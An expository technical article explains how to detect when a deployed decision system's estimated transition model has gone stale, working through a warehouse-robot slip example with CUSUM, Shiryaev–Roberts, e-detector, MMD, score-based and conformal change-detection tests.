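# Detecting when a deployed decision system's transition model has gone stale

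## What is an estimated transition operator, and when has it gone stale?

Many automated systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the system faces next. For example, a warehouse robot picks a route, or a collision-avoidance unit in a cockpit advises the pilot to climb. Such a system needs an estimate of what is likely to follow from each action. Engineers usually build this estimate from records of past operation, and it stays in use while floors wear and machine parts degrade. If conditions change enough from those in the records, the system keeps choosing actions using probabilities that are no longer accurate.

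The usual mathematical framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* describe the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position, and its *actions* are the moves open to the system. A *reward* scores each step. The *transition operator*, often called the transition kernel, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ for every current state s and action a. For each pair (s, a), these probabilities add up to one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system learns its policy from the rewards that its actions bring.

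Outside games and purpose-built simulations, nobody can look up the transition operator, so a deployed system relies on an estimate of it, called a *transition model*. This model is either a table of frequencies or a neural network.

### Estimating the operator by counting

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a junction. The state is "at the edge of the junction", the action is "cross", and the next state is either "across" or "slipped". The warehouse has logged 20 slips in 1,000 crossings, so the natural estimate of the slip probability is 20/1,000 = 0.02.

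Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for problems small enough to fit in a table. Let C(s, a, s′) be the number of times that action a in state s led to s′. Then

P̂(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / Σ C(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over all next states s″. This ratio is the maximum-likelihood estimate: no other set of probabilities makes the recorded transitions more likely. It approaches the true operator as records accumulate, provided that every record comes from the same operator.

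The plain ratio can be badly wrong when there are few records. For example, ten crossings without a slip would give a slip probability of zero. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a common fix, which adds a small prior weight to the count of every possible next state. With a weight of 2, the paper's formula gives an estimate of 1/12, or about 0.08, for the ten crossings, and still gives 0.021 for the full log of 1,000 crossings.

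The standard error of the robot's estimate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.0044. Engineers who need a stated level of confidence put an interval around each probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) names the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for proportions, as a suitable choice. For 20 slips in 1,000, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. Brorholt and colleagues also use intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how rare slips are. For the same log and confidence, the Hoeffding interval extends 0.043 either side of the estimate, nearly ten times the standard error, so the choice of interval can greatly change the worst case.

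### What transition models are for

Planning is the oldest use of an estimated transition operator. One example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the designated successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that large airliners carry today. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that TCAS uses hand-written rules, while the designers of ACAS X derive its alerts from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the underlying MDP. The state contains the speeds and relative position of the two aircraft, the transition model describes the random course of the encounter, and any separation below 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically incurs a large penalty. The designers solve this MDP in advance and load a table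 of the resulting values onto the aircraft. An error in the transition model can therefore affect any entry in the table, which the aircraft consults in flight but does not recompute.

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions whose predicted risk is too high. Brorholt and colleagues' version computes, for each action, the best achievable probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, and permits the action if that probability is high enough. If no action passes, it permits only those close to the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states that the protection holds "within the assumed model". The same paper shows that common probabilistic shields can let a policy exceed the intended risk limit even when the model is exact, because each step looks acceptable on its own. An accident rate above the limit therefore does not prove that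 the transition model is wrong.

Transition models also serve as simulators. Luo and colleagues describe how a system can practise inside its model, where errors do no real harm, and how engineers can use the same model to evaluate policies that have never run in the real environment. A *world model* is a neural network that extends this idea to rich inputs such as video by predicting the next observation or state. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), roboticists use such networks, most of which predict future images, for control, planning, simulation, evaluation and generating training data. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates two distributions that an image predictor merges: the probability of the next state, and the probability of an observation given the state. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a dirty lens spoils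 the predicted images without changing how objects move. Zhu's formulation also holds both distributions constant over time within any one environment, and Brorholt and colleagues likewise assume a static environment, but drift violates this assumption.

### When a model counts as stale

The robot crosses the junction five times per mission, and the warehouse allows a risk of at most 0.15 that it slips at least once. If crossings are independent, the estimated slip probability of 0.02 gives a predicted risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096. The *safety margin*, the gap between predicted and permitted risk, is 0.054. The requirement is met as long as the true slip probability per crossing is at most 0.032, which is 0.012 above the estimate.

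Then the floor wears, and the true slip probability rises to 0.05, which raises the true risk per mission to about 0.23. The transition model still uses 0.02. Its error of 0.03 is two and a half times what the users allowed for, so the model is *stale*. If the slip probability had risen only to 0.025, the operator would have drifted but the model would not be stale, because the risk per mission would have stayed near 0.12. Staleness depends on how much error the users tolerate as well as on the state of the floor. It also differs from ordinary inaccuracy. A model built from only ten crossings may be just as wrong, but more records of the same kind would correct it.

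Two measures of the distance between probability distributions recur throughout the subject. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a finite number of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. At the junction the old distribution is (0.98, 0.02) and the new one is (0.95, 0.05), so the distance is ½(0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

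D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(s′) log [Q(s′) / P(s′)].

KL divergence is the average evidence per observation against P when the data come from Q. It has no upper limit and is infinite if Q allows an outcome to which P gives probability zero, which is another reason to smooth the counts. Total variation never exceeds one, and it limits the error in any one-step prediction of risk. KL divergence is also a standard training objective for neural transition models, as Luo and colleagues explain, since minimising it fits the network's predicted distribution to the recorded next states.

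A realistic model has thousands of state-action pairs, each with its own distance. Luo and colleagues point out that the largest distance is hard to assess in practice, and that the training objective reflects an average weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. That average can be low even when the model is seriously wrong at one junction.

### Sampling error and drift

The error of a transition model at any moment has two sources. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, separates them with a short argument that carries over to the next states of a single state-action pair. Suppose that the estimate P̂ uses the latest r records, each from a distribution that may differ slightly from the one before. Let P̄ be the average of those r distributions and P_now the current one. By the triangle inequality, with d for total variation distance,

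d(P_now, P̂) ≤ d(P̄, P̂) + d(P_now, P̄).

The first term on the right is *sampling error*. With k possible next states and r records, it shrinks in proportion to √(k/r), so quadrupling the number of records halves it. The second term is the error due to drift, and more records of the same age don't reduce it. If the distribution can move by at most Δ between consecutive records, this term can grow to (r − 1)Δ, because a longer log includes older records. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) finds the same tradeoff in a broad class of learning problems, with one term that falls as 1/√r and another that rises with rΔ.

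A log of 10,000 crossings from before the wear would have cut the standard error of the robot's estimate from 0.0044 to 0.0014, but the estimate would still lie 0.03 below the truth. The log is enough to calculate the sampling error but not the drift, because all its entries predate the change. Mazzetto stresses the same asymmetry in his setting, where nobody can estimate the drift term directly because there is only one sample from each successive distribution.

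Updating the model by adding new records to the old ones can make its estimates seem more precise than they are. After 1,000 further crossings on the worn floor, the combined log would contain about 70 slips in 2,000 crossings, an estimate of 0.035 with a standard error of about 0.004. The usual 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 0.027 to 0.043, excluding both the old slip probability and the new one. Such intervals account only for sampling error unless they are built to allow for change. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, 2022) partly addresses this with interval estimates that can move when new data contradict the earlier data.

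### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

*Drift* is any change over time in the true transition operator. Its speed and shape determine what a detector has to look for. The literature on concept drift, which concerns changes in the data that a predictive model receives, has useful terms for describing it. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by the positions in the data at which it begins and ends. In sudden drift, these positions coincide at a single *change point*, as when a motor fails or somebody spills oil on the junction.

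The benchmark paper calls drift gradual when old and new behaviour alternate, with the new becoming steadily more frequent, and incremental when behaviour slides continuously through intermediate values. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers also count incremental drift as gradual. That broader usage suits machinery, where wear rarely has a clear beginning. If each crossing raised the slip probability by 0.00001, the robot would need 3,000 crossings to go from 0.02 to 0.05, and no day would look different from the one before. The running example simplifies this process to one jump so that delay can be measured from a definite moment.

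In recurring drift, earlier conditions return, as when a floor is slippery every winter. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) represents this with a hidden parameter that rises and falls, for instance along a noisy sine wave, and changes the transition probabilities. A model's age is a poor guide to its error under this kind of drift, because a model estimated last winter may fit better than one estimated last month.

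One physical system can show all of these patterns. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover whose components degrade slowly and which also returns to terrain it has crossed before. The paper's experiments use a cruder form of change. In one, a simulated running robot loses a leg and regains it at intervals of a million time steps, and the learning system is notified of each change. Coursey and colleagues say they did this to study adaptation without the errors of a separate detector. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the results leave out the period when a deployed system still acts on the old estimate because it has not yet detected the change.

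### Changes that leave the transition operator alone

Papers in this area use their terms loosely. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) uses "non-stationarity" for a change in any part of the decision problem, including the rewards, observations, available actions and goals. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) includes changed rewards in "model drift". For a system that depends on predicted transitions, these changes are different faults that need different repairs.

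The cleanest separation comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They break one step of interaction into five mechanisms: the choice of starting state, the production of observations, the execution of the policy, the transition and the reward. A shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. Changes in the states that the system visits, or in its average return, are consequences, and several different causes can produce them. Applied to the junction, the separation looks like this:

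| What changes | Example | True slip probability per crossing | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition operator | The floor wears | Rises from 0.02 to 0.05 | More slips per crossing |
| Reward | Managers raise the penalty for late delivery | Stays at 0.02 | The same slips per crossing, perhaps on other routes |
| Sensor | The slip detector misses half of all slips | Stays at 0.02 | About 0.01 recorded slips per crossing |
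| Policy | The planner sends the robot across ten times per mission | Stays at 0.02 | More missions with a slip, the same slips per crossing |

The last row can mislead anyone who monitors missions rather than crossings. With ten crossings at the old slip probability, the risk per mission rises from 0.096 to 0.18, although the floor is no more slippery. Something similar may explain a complaint about TCAS. Katz and colleagues report that its design rests on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that were right for the 1990s, and that it has issued many nuisance alerts as traffic has grown. Denser traffic changes which encounters arise, but not necessarily how a given encounter unfolds.

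Simultaneous changes can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, the probability that a robot starts on the left falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and its camera begins to produce mirror images. The camera therefore reports "left" as often as before, and the changes become visible only once the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way. A more dangerous case can occur at the junction. If floor wear raises the slip rate to 0.05 per crossing while the slip detector begins to miss 60 per cent of slips, the log still shows 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 slips per crossing, and no test on that log can reveal the wear.

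What counts as drift also depends on what the state includes. In the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues, moving obstacles cause a shift only when the rule governing their movement changes. Lee and Shim note that a changed outcome for the same state and action can also mean that the state description is incomplete. If the robot's state included floor wear, a single constant operator could describe how the slip probability depends on wear. Designers omit such variables because they cannot measure them or did not foresee them, and the variables' effects then appear in the data as drift.

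### Why state frequencies alone do not suffice

A change in how often the system visits each state is not a reliable sign that the transition operator has changed. Lee and Shim list comparisons of visited states among the established approaches to drift detection. These comparisons produce false alarms when a new policy sends the system to new states, and they can also miss a large change in the transition operator.

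Suppose an automatic door on the robot's route is either open or closed and switches with probability q each minute. In the long run it must close as often as it opens, and because both switches have the same probability, it is open half the time whatever the value of q. A door with q = 0.1 and a door with q = 0.5 are therefore open equally often, but their transition operators differ by 0.4 in total variation in either state. If the door is open now and the robot needs it to stay open for the next five minutes, the probability that it does is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for the first door and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, for the second.

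The two doors differ in how often each pair of successive states occurs. With the slower door, "open, then still open" makes up 45 per cent of all pairs and "open, then closed" 5 per cent. With the faster door, each makes up 25 per cent. Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, build their detector on such pairs for this reason. They prove that two transition operators yield different pair frequencies whenever they differ on a set of states in which the original process spends a positive share of its time. This condition is needed because a change confined to states that the process never enters does not affect the data.

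That result concerns processes without actions. In an MDP, the corresponding unit is the triple of state, action and next state. Raw frequencies of triples can again mislead, because they shift whenever the policy does. Dividing each triple's count by the number of times the system took that action in that state removes most of this problem and gives the counting estimate again. Sequential tests such as CUSUM, which adds up evidence for a change until it reaches a threshold, can therefore score each next state by its probability given the preceding state and action.

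## How do sequential tests detect a change in transition probabilities?

A sequential test such as CUSUM detects a change sooner with a lower threshold, but it also raises more false alarms. How well engineers can set the threshold depends on what they know about the old and new transition operators, and setting it is easiest when they know both.

### CUSUM with both operators known

Let P be the old operator and Q the new one. When action a in state s leads to s′, the log-likelihood ratio

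ℓ = log [Q(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a)]

is positive if the transition is more likely under Q than under P, and negative if it is less likely. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up these scores without letting the total fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with W_0 = 0.

The test raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2025) gives an equivalent rule, which sums the scores from each possible change point to the present and compares the largest sum with b. Resetting W_t to zero finds this largest sum without a separate search, because once the scores since some moment add up to less than zero, a later change point fits the data better.

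Suppose the engineers know that the slip probability at the warehouse junction is 0.02 on a sound floor and 0.05 on a worn one. A slip then adds ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.916 to the statistic, and a safe crossing adds ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.031. A short stretch of the log might look like this:

| Crossings | Outcome | Sum of scores | Statistic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | −0.031 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Slip | +0.916 | 0.916 |
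| 3 to 12 | Ten safe | −0.311 | 0.605 |
| 13 | Slip | +0.916 | 1.522 |
| 14 to 73 | Sixty safe | −1.865 | 0 (reset) |

The average score per crossing is −0.012 on the sound floor, so the statistic keeps returning to zero. On the worn floor it is +0.016, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, so the statistic climbs. With a threshold of 9.21, either eleven slips in a row or 30 slips spread over 600 crossings would raise the alarm.

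The average score is zero at a slip probability of about 0.033, so mild wear that raises the slip probability to 0.025 produces no steady climb. At this junction, 0.033 happens to be close to 0.032, the highest slip probability at which the risk per mission stays within its limit. In general, the choice of Q determines which changes the test detects, so engineers can choose Q so that the test does not respond to harmless drift.

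In a larger MDP, each transition contributes the score for its own state-action pair, and pairs with unchanged probabilities contribute zero. The policy's probability of choosing an action appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full likelihood ratio, so it cancels, and a new policy alone does not count as evidence of drift.

### Why the threshold limits false alarms

The threshold of 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 crossings. A betting game shows why. Before each crossing, a new gambler joins with one coin. After the crossing, every gambler's money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio Q/P, which is 2.5 for a slip and 0.969 for a safe crossing. While the floor is sound, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1. The game is therefore fair, and after t crossings the gamblers together hold t coins on average.

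For each possible change time, a likelihood ratio compares the probability of the transitions since then under the changed model with their probability under the original model. The CUSUM statistic is the logarithm of the largest of these ratios, or zero if that logarithm is negative. The related *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic is the sum of the ratios, and it follows the recursion R_t = (Q/P) × (R_{t−1} + 1), where Q and P are the probabilities of the latest transition under the changed and original models.

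Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, turn this property into a general definition. An *e-detector* is a non-negative statistic M that, as long as nothing has changed, satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ that uses only past and present data. In the game, this means that the expected fortune at the moment of stopping cannot exceed the expected number of coins brought in. Now let N be the first time that M reaches 1/α. At that moment M is at least 1/α, so

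1/α ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N],

and E[N] is the ARL. If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, the ARL is infinite and the bound still holds. Nothing in the argument requires independent observations. It is enough that the average multiplier is at most one given everything that has happened so far, which is true for any Markov chain when P is correct.

The ARL is an average, and individual false alarms can come much earlier. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a companion bound. With a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. For A = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm within the first 1,000 crossings is therefore at most 10 per cent.

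Shin and colleagues point out that the bound can also be very loose for CUSUM. At the junction, following the statistic from one reset to the next gives a true ARL of roughly a million crossings, about a hundred times the guaranteed figure. A threshold near 4.5 would be enough for an ARL of 10,000. The bound is much tighter for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, whose ARL equals its expected value at the alarm. That value lies between 10,000 and about 25,000, because a single slip can multiply the statistic by at most 2.5. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts wherever engineers cannot calibrate a CUSUM threshold by calculation or simulation.

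Both the guarantee and the calibration depend on P being correct. The warehouse's log of 1,000 crossings is compatible with slip probabilities up to about 0.031. If the true value on the sound floor had been 0.03, the average multiplier would be 1.015, and the game would favour the gamblers. The ARL of the CUSUM test with threshold 9.21 would then fall from about a million crossings to roughly 7,000, below the nominal guarantee, even though nothing had drifted. An alarm can therefore result from a poor original estimate.

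### A Bayesian alternative

If engineers also know roughly how often changes occur, they can calculate the probability that no change has happened yet. Ford, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Exactly Optimal Quickest Change Detection of Markov Chains*, assume that a change arrives with the same small probability ρ at each step. They prove that raising the alarm when the no-change probability falls to a fixed level h minimizes a weighted sum of the expected delay and the probability of a false alarm.

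Let m be the no-change probability before a transition, and let p_old and p_new be the probabilities of that transition under the two operators. The updated value is

m′ = (1 − ρ) p_old m / [p_old m + p_new (1 − m)].

With ρ = 1/10,000 and m = 0.99, one slip at the junction lowers m to 0.975. The formula involves only the latest transition, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of states. If the model and the prior are right, the probability that the alarm precedes the change is at most h.

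The method can fail when the two operators are too similar. Ford and colleagues show that once the no-change probability is low, the prior can tend to keep pushing it down, even when the data are ordinary. At the junction, this becomes a danger if the prior puts the average time to a change below about 83 crossings. A more realistic average for floor wear would be in the thousands, but that threshold is higher for faint changes.

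### When the new operator is unknown

Engineers rarely know in advance how badly a floor will wear, and a test tuned to 0.05 is not the best one for 0.10. The classical solution is the *generalised likelihood ratio*, which fits the new operator to the data since each possible change point and uses the fitted probabilities in place of Q. In *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work that does this for Markov chains with a known old operator. They note that this work is limited to chains with finitely many states or operators given by a formula with a few parameters.

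Fitting the slip probability and scoring it on the same data exaggerates the evidence. Suppose the window contains a single crossing. If the robot slips, the best-fitting slip probability is 1 and the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. If it crosses safely, the best fit is 0 and the ratio is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. On the sound floor, the ratio therefore averages 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1.02 = 2, whereas a fair bet would average 1. So the e-detector argument no longer applies, and the threshold needs separate calibration. Shin and colleagues also note that most theory for this test concerns the limit of very rare false alarms.

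It also requires a lot of computation, because the number of possible change points grows with the length of the log. A common remedy is to fit only the most recent observations. The best window length for a given false-alarm rate depends on the size of the change, which the engineers do not know. If the window is too short, the estimates are erratic, since 200 crossings of the sound floor contain only four slips on average. A window that is too long mixes in old data after a change.

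A small modification restores the guarantee. The test predicts each transition using only the data that came before it. Suppose the 200 crossings before the present one include 9 slips. Adding half a count to each outcome gives a predicted slip probability of 9.5/201 = 0.047. If the next crossing is a slip, the score is ln(0.047/0.02), or about 0.86. Because the prediction q̂ was fixed in advance, the average ratio under the old operator is

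Σ P(s′) × q̂(s′)/P(s′) = Σ q̂(s′) = 1,

so the bet is fair again, and a threshold of ln(10,000) again gives an ARL of at least 10,000. Poor predictions slow the growth of the evidence after a change, but they do not invalidate the bound.

Engineers can also run several tests at once, for example by averaging the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics for new slip probabilities of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.15. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the threshold stays the same. If only one of the three probabilities matches the change, its statistic must reach up to three times the threshold to raise an alarm. On the logarithmic scale, that adds at most ln 3 = 1.1, which is small compared with the threshold of 9.21. Averaging also requires no estimation while the system runs.

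### When both operators are unknown

All of these tests need P, but the *non-partitioned* e-detector of Saha and Ramdas does not. Earlier e-detectors require engineers to divide the possible distributions into "before" and "after" groups in advance. This one puts them all in a single class and tests whether any one member can explain the whole record.

For each candidate constant operator R, the test calculates a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of the evidence against R, with a new starting point at each observation. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these sums reaches A. If nothing has changed, the true operator is one of the candidates, so the smallest sum cannot exceed the true operator's sum. Because the true operator's sum is an e-detector, the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is at least A.

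Saha and Ramdas work this out for a Markov chain with two states, such as the automatic door on the robot's route. The chain has two unknowns: p, the probability that a closed door opens, and q, the probability that an open door stays open. The user specifies a number κ, and the test considers all values of p and q between κ and 1 − κ. For every possible starting point it keeps four counts, one for each kind of transition. If the door has been closed n times since that starting point and opened on k of those occasions, the predicted probability of opening next time is

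(k + ½)/(n + 1).

A second estimate of the same form applies to the open door. For each transition since the starting point, the test divides the predicted probability by the probability under a candidate (p, q). The product of these ratios is the evidence against that candidate.

If the door's switching probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per minute, the log of the evidence against the old operator grows by about 0.51 per minute in the long run. For the worn floor, it grows by 0.016 per crossing.

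The data from before the change are essential to this test. Observations from after the change are perfectly consistent with a constant operator equal to the new one, and only the earlier record can rule that candidate out. A change that comes too soon may therefore stay hidden forever. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit of this kind for independent observations and for detectors whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If the change comes after T observations, the probability of ever detecting it is at most

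[T × D(P ‖ Q) + ln 2] / ln(1/α).

Crossings of the junction are independent as long as the floor stays the same, so the formula applies to them. With α = 1/10,000 and a change after 100 crossings, the limit is about 0.21, however long the monitoring continues. If the change comes after 1,000 crossings, the formula gives a value above one and so imposes no limit. This is a good reason to feed the original log into the detector before deployment.

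The test requires a lot of computation. At time t, evaluating the sum for one choice of p and q involves t starting points, and the test must search over p and q for the smallest sum. Because the sum is convex, any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. The authors suggest discarding some starting points to reduce the work. Their only Markov example is the two-state chain. A table with k states has k(k − 1) unknown probabilities for each action, so extending the test directly to larger tables would require a much larger search.

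### Comparing recent data with a reference set

Tables of counts do not suit continuous states such as positions and speeds. Chen, Tang and Gupta's detector works without estimating any probabilities. It keeps m reference pairs of successive states from before deployment and a buffer of the r most recent pairs, and measures how different the two sets are.

The measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a similarity function k, also known as a kernel, which is unrelated to the term "transition kernel". A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

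(average similarity within the recent pairs) + (average similarity within the reference pairs) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

For the door, a simple similarity function assigns 1 to identical pairs and 0 to all others. With this function, the MMD between pairs from the slow door and pairs from the fast door is 0.4.

Even without a change, the two samples differ by chance, so the estimated MMD is usually above zero. The test subtracts an allowance for this sampling error, plus a small amount ε, so the average score is negative before a change. It then sums the scores as CUSUM does.

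The false-alarm guarantee needs the chain to forget its starting point quickly. Formally, the authors assume *Doeblin's condition*: there is a number of steps l, a probability λ > 0 and a distribution φ such that, from any starting state, the distribution after l steps includes at least a share λ of φ. Stable linear systems with suitable bounded disturbances satisfy it. A machine that can settle permanently into either of two modes does not. Under this condition, and for a sufficiently high threshold b, the ARL is at least of the order of

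(2/3) exp[4ε(b − C)/C²], where C = 2(l + 1)/λ.

Raising the threshold b makes false alarms exponentially rarer, but the formula is hard to use for choosing b because engineers seldom know l and λ. Even with C at its minimum of 4 and ε = 0.1, an ARL of 10,000 would require a threshold of about 390. With the similarity function above, each observation adds less than 1.5, so an alarm would take more than 250 steps even for the largest possible change. In the paper's simulations, the allowance is instead calibrated so that the score stays negative on data without a change. The simulated process has four dimensions, and either the variance of the noise doubles or its mean shifts. The plotted statistic rises soon after the change in both cases, but the paper reports no average false-alarm interval or detection delay, so the experiment does not show how the calibrated test performs over many runs.

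This approach suits changes for which the MMD between the old and new distributions of outcomes exceeds the allowance. At the junction, that MMD is only 0.042, while the theoretical allowance with 1,000 reference pairs and 200 recent ones is at least √(1/1,000) + √(1/200), or about 0.10. Calibration can reduce the allowance, but the theorem then provides no numerical ARL.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by dividing the data into separate blocks of m observations and scoring each block once. Processing n observations takes on the order of mn operations instead of m²n, so blocks of 100 require about one hundredth as many operations. Their exponential bound on the ARL requires sufficiently long blocks but not a high threshold. In their simulations, the block test also has shorter delays for the same ARL. However, it can raise an alarm only at the end of a block, and the user must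 subtract a constant smaller than the MMD between the old and new processes. Choosing that constant requires some idea of the smallest change that matters.

Both tests apply to processes without actions, so in an MDP they work only while the policy stays fixed. A new policy can cause a false alarm. The likelihood-ratio tests avoid this because they condition on the action.

### Learned scores for high-dimensional states

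When the state has dozens of continuous variables, a similarity function may miss subtle changes, and a likelihood may be too hard to compute. Many neural models give the probability density of the next state only up to a normalising constant, which is a difficult integral. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh therefore use the *conditional score*, the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the next state y. The normalising constant does not depend on y, so taking the gradient removes it.

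From this gradient they calculate the *Hyvärinen score*,

S(y, x; p) = ½ ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖² + Δ log p(y | x),

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to the components of y. In place of the log-likelihood ratio, their CUSUM test adds up S(y, x; p) − S(y, x; q), with p for the old operator and q for the new. The average of this difference is negative before the change and positive after it. For a next position that is normally distributed with a fixed variance σ², and a change that shifts only its mean, the difference equals the log-likelihood ratio divided by σ². In that case the test is ordinary CUSUM on a different scale. Because the method needs derivatives, it does not apply to a yes-or-no outcome such as a slip.

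A neural network learns the conditional score from recorded pairs of successive states. The test needs one network for the old operator and another for the new, and both need training data. This significantly limits its use for monitoring a deployed system. The method suits a known fault that engineers have recorded or simulated, such as a failing motor, but it does not readily extend to a kind of change nobody has yet observed.

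To obtain a false-alarm bound, the authors cap each score at ±M. Doeblin's condition then gives an ARL of at least

(2√2/3) exp[4δ(b − μ)/μ²],

where −δ is the average capped score before a change and μ is a constant that depends on the cap and on how fast the chain forgets its past. They acknowledge that μ is difficult to estimate and set it to 2.05 times the cap in their experiments. By its definition, however, μ is at least four times the cap. The curve they plot as a lower bound therefore illustrates exponential growth, but it is not a guaranteed ARL.

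The empirical results are more informative. On a simulated ten-dimensional process, the networks' relative errors are 2.0 per cent for the old operator and 3.6 per cent for the new. False-alarm intervals, measured on a run of a million steps without a change, lengthen rapidly as the threshold rises. In one illustrated run the alarm comes 16 steps after the change. Another test uses motion-capture recordings with 93 joint angles per frame, where the change from one activity to another, such as from running to jumping, is far larger than gradual wear.

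### Conformal test martingales

*Conformal test martingales* check whether anything has changed without a model of the data. The test gives each observation a number that measures how unusual it is, ranks that number among all those seen so far, and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly over that range. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. If nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α by Ville's inequality, a standard result on fair games.

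This is a stronger guarantee than an ARL. An ARL of 10,000 permits repeated false alarms over a long deployment, whereas here the probability of ever raising one is at most α. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that the stricter guarantee inevitably makes detection slower when the change comes late.

The p-values behave in this way only if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally likely. Raw Markov data usually are not. For the slow door, which switches with probability 0.1, the sequence open, open, closed, closed has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405. The same observations in the order open, closed, open, closed have probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, so the first order is 81 times more likely. A test of exchangeability can detect this dependence and raise an alarm even though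 the door's behaviour has not changed.

One remedy is to run a separate test for each state-action pair. As long as the operator is constant, the next states that follow visits to the same pair are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. The record of outcomes at the junction already has this form. But running separate tests splits the data, which leaves little evidence for rarely visited pairs.

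WATCH (2025), a monitoring method by Prinster and colleagues, relaxes the assumption differently, using weighted conformal martingales. It weights earlier observations to correct for a change in the mix of inputs, so that a mild shift does not by itself cause an alarm. It is also designed to distinguish such shifts from a change in the outcome for a given input. If the input is a state-action pair and the outcome is the next state, this means distinguishing a new policy from a new transition operator. The correction depends on good estimates of the weights. In principle, weights could also account for the order of Markov data, but calculating them would require the transition probabilities that are in doubt.

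Another difficulty is that observations made after a change join the pool against which the test ranks later ones. If the pool holds 1,000 observations from before the change and 1,000 from after it, half of the pool reflects the new conditions, and further observations from those conditions look ordinary. The evidence of a change therefore weakens as more data arrives from the new conditions. Liu and colleagues describe a solution by Shaer and colleagues (2026), which ranks every new observation against a fixed reference set collected before deployment.

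A fixed reference set is only a sample from the old distribution, so the ranks carry a small permanent bias that a gambler could exploit even if nothing changed. The method therefore subtracts a correction from every bet. A standard correction is based on the band √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the size of the reference set and δ is the probability that the sample falls outside the band. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most α + (1 − α)δ. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is just under 0.06.

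The charge can make a small change undetectable. Suppose the robot records a continuous measure of wheel slippage, and the slips are the crossings with the highest readings. When the slip probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the average rank rises only from 0.500 to 0.515. With 1,000 reference crossings and δ = 0.05, the band is 0.043 wide, which is more than the 0.015 rise, so the bet loses money on average however long the test runs. Detecting this change would require more than 8,000 reference crossings. Liu and colleagues mention bands whose width varies with rank, which might help with rare extremes.

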